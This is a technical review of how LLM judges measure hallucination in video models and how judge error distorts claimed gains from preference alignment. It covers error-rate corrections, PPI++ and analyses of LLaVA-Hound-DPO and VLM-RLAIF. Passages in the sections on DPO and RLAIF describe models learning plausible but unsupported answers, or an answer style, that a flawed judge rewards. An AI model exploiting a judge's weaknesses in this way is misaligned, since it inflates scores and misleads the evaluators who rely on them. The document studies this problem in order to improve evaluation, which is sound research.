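*ARGUS*, a framework for measuring hallucination and omission in video captions, uses GPT-4o as its judge. The judge compares each line of a model's caption with a human caption and counts the line as a hallucination if the human caption contradicts it or leaves it undetermined. To find omissions, the judge checks the human caption against the model's.

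In a study of the judge's hallucination verdicts, 26 graduate students watched clips, saw the verdict on each line, and said whether they agreed. On average, each student reviewed 3.54 clips and agreed with 91.26% of the verdicts per clip.

The judge and the raters disagreed on 8.8% of lines. The judge called 8.0% of lines hallucinations when the raters accepted them, and it accepted only 0.8% that the raters rejected. Most of the lines that only the judge rejected described visual details. A typical example is a flower in the background that the human caption doesn't mention.

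These errors are a larger share of the hallucination verdicts than of all verdicts. If the judge marks 40% of lines as hallucinations and raters reject 8 of those 40 points, one hallucination verdict in five is wrong. With the 0.8 points of hallucinations that the judge missed added, raters would put the rate at about 33%.

*ARGUS* presents this strictness as an advantage because a line that the judge accepts is very likely to be true. That is a fair argument for using the judge to collect reliable lines. It is less convincing for comparing models, since the judge will wrongly mark more lines as hallucinations when a model correctly describes more of the background.

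The 0.8-point figure is probably a minimum, because the raters saw the judge's verdicts and may not have looked closely at lines the judge had passed.

The human study also casts doubt on the conclusion in *ARGUS* that models invent content more often than they contradict the video. About two thirds of the hallucinations that GPT-4o found were undetermined lines and one third were contradictions, and the undetermined share was higher for better models. But undetermined lines include true details that the human caption left out, and better models may notice more of them. Raters who watched the videos would have to check the undetermined lines separately to settle this.

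Changing the judge would not remove any bias in the reference captions. Four other language models ranked the tested models much as GPT-4o did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97, but they all used the same references. Some of those references come from an earlier benchmark, VDC, where people corrected captions drafted by GPT-4o. *ARGUS* reasonably treats the high correlations as evidence that GPT-4o did not inflate its own score as a judge. However, if the corrected references still contain the details GPT-4o tends to include, GPT-4o's own captions would have an advantage with every judge.

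### Claim-level scores and overall preferences

Even if a judge assesses every claim correctly, its total score may not match people's opinion of the answer. Suppose a reference for the dog video contains three claims about the action and five about the background. One description covers all five background details but only one part of the action, so its recall is 75%. Another covers the whole action and one background detail, so its recall is 50%. Many people would prefer the second description. LF-VideoQA reduces this problem by separating core claims from context claims, but it still counts every core claim equally.

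*AuroraCap* (2024) compares claim-level scores with people's overall preferences. Its measure, VDCscore, tests a detailed caption with a series of short question-answer pairs. With 20 question-answer pairs per caption, VDCscore had a Pearson correlation of over 0.86 with a human Elo ranking, which rates each model from people's choices between two captions. CLIP, which compares a whole caption with the images, correlated at only 0.39. *AuroraCap* suggests that CLIP's text encoder can't detect one or two small errors in a long caption.

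Of these results, this one comes closest to comparing claim-level and holistic scoring on the same captions, and the claim-level score did much better. But CLIP is a weak substitute for a GPT judge that reads the whole caption, so the difference doesn't show how much splitting the caption helped. The correlation is also at the system level, so its precision depends heavily on the number of models. With ten models, a correlation of 0.86 would have a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.97.

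*Tarsier2* also reports human preferences between its own model's descriptions and those of Tarsier-34B, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These preferences can show whether people favor the model that AutoDQ ranks higher, but not whether AutoDQ judged any particular event correctly.

Comparing different benchmarks would not settle the question either. *Narrative Aligned Long Form Video Question Answering* (2026) has open-ended questions about 88 full-length films, and according to Shaar and colleagues it grades each answer as a whole. A language model generates the questions and reference answers, and automatic steps validate and refine them. If a judge agreed with people less on this benchmark than on LF-VideoQA, the films, questions or references could be the reason.

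A direct test would have one judge score the same set of long answers twice, once as a whole and once claim by claim. People who had watched the videos would do the same. Researchers could then compare each of the judge's scores with the people's overall scores, and check the verdicts on individual claims separately. The people would also need to judge claims that the reference doesn't mention, because otherwise the test would again miss many possible hallucinations.

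## What does judge error do to a claim that preference alignment reduced hallucination?

Judge error makes a real improvement look smaller if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates before and after training. If those rates change, the judge's scores can rise even if the answers are no better. Two studies of preference alignment for video models report average accuracy gains of 8 and 11 percentage points, but automatic judges produced these figures, and the benchmark tables contain no human ratings of the answers.

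### How judge error enters a comparison

Let p be the true share of a model's answers that are correct. The judge's sensitivity, Se, is the chance that it accepts a correct answer, and its specificity, Sp, is the chance that it rejects a wrong one. The share of answers that the judge accepts is then:

Observed share = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp) = (1 − Sp) + p(Se + Sp − 1)

If Se and Sp are the same for two models, the term 1 − Sp cancels when one share is subtracted from the other:

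Observed difference = (Se + Sp − 1) × true difference

With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, a true rise from 0.50 to 0.60 appears as a rise from 0.525 to 0.610. The judge understates the gain by 1.5 points but still ranks the models correctly.

Training can also change the error rates. Preference alignment may make answers longer or more fluent, for example, and either change could affect how often the judge notices a mistake. In general, if p′, Se′ and Sp′ are the values after training:

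Observed gain = (Se + Sp − 1)(p′ − p) + p′(Se′ − Se) + (1 − p′)(Sp − Sp′)

Only the first term reflects better answers. The table shows how the other two can create a gain or hide one.

| | True share correct | Se | Sp | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.525 |
| Real gain, same error rates | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.610 |
| No gain, judge accepts more wrong answers | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.575 |
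| Real gain, judge rejects more correct answers | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.550 |

Two of the human checks described earlier suggest how much Sp can vary. Calculated from the counts for Moment-Video's short answers, Sp was about 0.98. For TempCompass's captions, it was about 0.76 if every disagreement was a caption that GPT-3.5 passed and people rejected. A fall from 0.98 to 0.76 would add 11 points to the score of a model whose true accuracy stayed at 0.50. The two figures come from different judges and benchmarks, so this only illustrates how large the effect could be.

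For a claim about hallucination, a "correct" answer has to be one with no unsupported statements. The yes-or-no verdict in the Video-ChatGPT protocol only records whether an answer matches the reference, so even a perfect judge would give only indirect evidence about hallucination.

### Correcting the scores

If Se and Sp are known, the first formula can be solved for the true share:

p = (observed share + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

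Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula and estimates Se and Sp from a set of answers with human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction assumes the judge does better than random guessing. When Se + Sp is close to 1, the denominator is close to zero, so small errors in the estimates produce large errors in the result.

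In the example with no real gain, the correction works if researchers estimate the judge's Se and Sp separately for each model's answers. For the aligned model, (0.575 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 gives the true 0.50. If they estimate Se and Sp only from the original model's answers, the result is (0.575 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85, or 0.559, and the correction increases the false gain from 5 points to 5.9.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the test set has a different mix of answers from the human-labelled set, provided that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when the verdict also depends on which model wrote the answer. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on text questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic subjects. The table gives Gemma's lead over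 Qwen in percentage points, as estimated with two judges.

| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw judge scores | Corrected with shared error rates | Corrected with separate error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Mistral Large | 0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Math, Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | 14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | 13.7 |

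In biology, Gemma was better than Qwen, but the raw scores put it well behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it further behind. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed most of the bias, but the judge was so weak that the 95% interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

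PPI++, the method in the last column, starts from the human ratings and uses the judge to make them more precise:

Estimate = human average on the rated sample + λ × (judge's average on the full test set − judge's average on the rated sample)

The weight λ shrinks as the judge gets worse, so with a poor judge the estimate relies mostly on the human ratings. This method also needs a rated sample from each model. In Fiedler's biology test, the method correctly put Gemma ahead but greatly overstated its lead.

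Researchers can work out in advance how many ratings they need. Suppose people rate 200 random answers from each model, and the error rates match those in the example with no real gain. The next table applies the published formulas to this case. It leaves out the uncertainty from the full test set, which is small if the test set is large.

| Method | 95% margin of error for the gain |
|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | ±9.8 points |
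| Correction with separate error rates | ±7.3 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.8 points |

With 1,000 ratings per model, the margin for PPI++ would be ±2.6 points, so the judge is still useful after people have rated a sample, as long as those people watched the videos.

### What a model can learn from a judge's mistakes

In many alignment studies, a judge also chooses the training examples. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is:

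Loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, π_ref is the probability under the model before this training, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The formula reflects the video's true content only through the choice of which answer is preferred.

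Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and the judge has an Se of 0.95 and an Sp of 0.90. If each pair combines one answer the judge accepts with one it rejects, and the judge's errors are independent, the pairs break down as follows.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 85.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9.0% |
| Correct | Correct | 4.8% |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.5% |

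Most pairs train the model to answer correctly. In about one pair in eleven, however, both answers are wrong, and one is preferred because the judge accepted it. If the judge tends to accept a certain kind of wrong answer, such as one with plausible details that a caption does not rule out, the model can learn to produce more answers of that kind. The same judge would then accept a larger share of the model's wrong answers after training, so its Sp for that model would fall. A judge with unrelated weaknesses would be less affected, so it matters whether the judges used for training and evaluation are related models.

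### LLaVA-Hound-DPO

In *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) used GPT models at almost every stage. GPT-4V wrote detailed captions for 900,000 videos from ten frames each, and ChatGPT turned some of the captions into questions and reference answers. They fine-tuned Video-LLaVA on this material and used the resulting model to write six answers to each of 20,000 questions. ChatGPT then scored the answers from 1 to 5, using the reference answer and the caption but not the video. Each preference pair consisted of an answer that scored at least 3 and one that scored lower. DPO training on about 17,000 of these pairs produced LLaVA-Hound-DPO.

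On three existing datasets, average accuracy rose from 62.65% before DPO to 70.75% after it, with GPT-3.5 as the judge and the Video-ChatGPT prompt. If Se stayed at 0.95 and true accuracy did not change, Sp would have had to fall from 0.90 to 0.69 to produce this gain. That drop is very large, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. However, judge reliability has varied by a similar amount elsewhere. In AutoEval-Video, GPT-4 with a general prompt agreed with experts on 87.0% of a mixed set of answers but on only 69.5% of GPT-4V's answers.

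Zhang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with three versions of GPT-3.5.

| GPT-3.5 version | Average accuracy before DPO | Average accuracy after DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 74.83% | 82.03% | 7.20 points |
| June 2023 | 62.65% | 70.75% | 8.10 points |
| November 2023 | 67.76% | 77.61% | 9.85 points |

The gain does not depend on one version of GPT-3.5, but the detailed results suggest that the judge's error rates differ between models. On MSRVTT-QA, LLaMA-VID-13B scored 1.1 points above the pre-DPO LLaVA-Hound model with the June version and 1.0 point below it with the November version. A judge that does better than guessing and has the same Se and Sp for every model would always rank models by their true accuracy. Unless chance explains the reversal, at least one version must have different error rates for the two models, so one pair of error rates cannot correct all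 the scores.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-word reference answers in the existing datasets make it hard to detect hallucination. In one of their examples, the question is what a cartoon show is about, and the reference answer is "superhero". Before DPO, the model described a character in a spacesuit and invented a line in a speech bubble. After DPO, it said the show appeared to be about adventure and exploration. The second answer avoids the invented line but is much vaguer. A model can reduce hallucination by making fewer specific claims, and an accuracy score would not show how much detail was lost.

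For longer answers, the team built its own benchmark from GPT-4V's captions. The judge was the same March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 that had scored the training pairs. An answer counted as correct if it scored at least 3, the threshold that had also separated preferred from rejected answers. The benchmark therefore measures how well the model learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly. On the three datasets whose videos came from the same sources as the training data, average accuracy rose from 66.1% to 75.5%.

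Average scores on this benchmark rose less than the accuracy figures might suggest. On its MSVD-QA questions, accuracy rose by 6.65 points while the mean score rose from 3.09 to 3.12. If scores are whole numbers, moving 6.65% of answers from below 3 to 3 or higher adds at least 0.067 to the mean, so other scores must have fallen, perhaps because fewer answers received a 4 or 5. The same is true of the TGIF-QA questions, where accuracy rose by 7.87 points and the mean score by 0.05.

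Another experiment treated the reference answers as preferred and the model's own answers as rejected. Accuracy on the benchmark fell by about 3 points, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that a reward model helps. The result shows that preference training doesn't automatically raise the score, but not whether ChatGPT's choices worked better because they were more accurate or because they matched the judge's preferences.

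### What the LLaVA-Hound checks covered

To test the reward, Zhang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's scores with those of GPT-4V, which received frames from the videos. They used pairs of answers in which ChatGPT had preferred one to the other. After a content filter removed some of the material, 490 pairs remained.

| Source of the videos | GPT-4V agreed with ChatGPT's preference | GPT-4V disagreed | Ties | Agreement without ties |
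|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVid | 111 | 45 | 40 | 71.2% |
| VIDAL | 88 | 31 | 32 | 73.9% |
| ActivityNet | 87 | 31 | 25 | 73.7% |

With ties included, GPT-4V's scores clearly supported ChatGPT's choice in 58% of pairs. The two models' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.47, and for about a quarter of the answers they differed by more than 1.31 points on the five-point scale. The pairs were chosen so that ChatGPT's scores differed, which should, if anything, have raised the correlation. Zhang and colleagues describe the correlation as moderate and the support for their method as cautious, although their abstract refers to "robust alignment" with GPT-4V.

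GPT-4V also influenced both sets of scores, because it wrote the captions that ChatGPT used as evidence. If it misread a frame in the same way when captioning and when scoring, the two judges could agree on a wrong score.

Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025) report a later check in the conference version of the paper, in which human annotators examined GPT-4V's captions for 75 videos. The annotators found 21 inaccurate items in 14 captions and 12 missing items in eight, so they noticed no inaccuracy in about 81% of the captions. The check covered the captions the judge received as evidence, but not its verdicts. Neither version's main text reports human ratings of the answers before and after DPO, so the accuracy gain has no direct human support.

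The conference version also makes more modest claims. The first version presented the reward as a way to detect hallucinations and assess factuality, while the conference version refers mostly to answer quality. It adds a result on NExT-QA, where accuracy rose from 60.60% to 74.27%. It also recommends the team's own benchmark only for developing models and choosing settings, and calls the resulting figures indicative, because the captions contain errors. The team used the benchmark to select its best model before testing on the public datasets. GPT-3.5 therefore helped choose the training pairs and the final model, and then scored that model on the public datasets.

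### Learning from the model's own feedback

In *Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Videos using Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2024) kept the reward more separate from the judge. Their fine-tuned video model wrote two answers to a question and chose the better one, using captions of short segments of the video. They trained a separate reward model on 40,000 of these choices, then used reinforcement learning to train the video model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

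The resulting model, VLM-RLAIF, gained 9.2 points of accuracy on MSVD-QA, 10.6 on MSRVTT-QA and 13.2 on ActivityNet-QA in the Video-ChatGPT benchmarks. The table shows how the five holistic scores changed, and how much of the change occurred when the model made its choices without captions.

| Dimension | Before | After, no captions | After, with captions | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.79 | 3.26 | 3.63 | 0.84 |
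| Detail | 2.82 | 3.11 | 3.25 | 0.43 |
| Context | 3.37 | 3.74 | 4.00 | 0.63 |
| Temporal understanding | 2.28 | 2.78 | 3.23 | 0.95 |
| Consistency | 2.49 | 3.14 | 3.32 | 0.83 |

Captions give the model factual evidence about the video, so the further gain from adding them is consistent with a real improvement in accuracy. But 0.47 of the 0.84-point gain in correctness came without them. The model may have been able to identify its better answers from the video alone, or the training may have taught it a style that the judge scores higher.

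When a GPT judge scores the answers, the observed gain in average score equals the true gain plus any change in the judge's average bias. Human ratings of answers from before and after the training would reveal such a change.

Ahn and colleagues also report results that do not depend on a GPT judge. For text-to-video retrieval, they used CLIP to compare the model's descriptions with reference captions. The share of searches that ranked the right video first rose from 26.65% to 36.03% on MSVD and from 13.10% to 21.00% on MSRVTT. In action recognition, the accuracy of the model's first choice rose from 53.03% to 62.83% on UCF101 and from 38.58% to 44.75% on HMDB51. These gains make it less likely that the training only taught the model to produce answers that GPT-3.5 scores highly.

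Ahn and colleagues claim that the answers are better grounded in the video. The most direct evidence is a few examples in which they marked the unsupported phrases. The retrieval, recognition and question-answering tables contain only automatic scores, so they can't show how often such phrases occurred before and after training. For example, a description of a man playing a guitar could match the right video even if it also mentioned a dog that was not there. Ahn and colleagues also acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the AI model's own output.

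### Newer alignment methods

*PaMi-VDPO* (2025) builds on DPO and aims to reduce hallucination in video models. *LeanPO* (2025) proposes another form of preference optimization, and *Oracle-RLAIF* (2025) trains video models with ranked feedback. A ranking of several answers contains more information than a single pair, but if plausible inventions rank high, training will still reinforce them. For any of these methods, the human ratings that matter for a hallucination claim are those of answers from before and after training, by people who watched the videos.

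The human check of AVSCap-7B, the 2026 captioning model discussed earlier, would not support a claim that preference alignment reduced hallucination. People checked only whether captions covered the reference events, so their decisions don't measure how often captions included invented details.

### The case for relying on judges

Alignment researchers use judges partly because they cost less than human raters. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of scoring their training answers at under $20, compared with $3,000 for 10,000 human preferences in an earlier image project. A project that needs many thousands of training labels, and new ones whenever the model changes, could hardly collect them all from people.

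Checking the final result takes far fewer ratings. At the 30 cents per preference that those figures imply, 200 ratings for each of two models would cost $120, and 1,000 each would cost $600. Each rating would cost more for video, because watching a video and looking for unsupported statements takes longer than comparing two answers about an image, but even at ten times the price, the smaller check would cost $1,200.

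Researchers can also cite the same improvement across several judges and benchmarks, but this adds less support if those judges and benchmarks share the same flaws. The three versions of GPT-3.5 may all overrate the same style of answer, and two benchmarks built from GPT-4V's captions leave out many of the same details. Ahn and colleagues' retrieval and recognition results are more independent, because a preference for a certain style of answer is less likely to raise them. They are good evidence that the training improved the model in some way, but they don't show whether the model invents fewer details.
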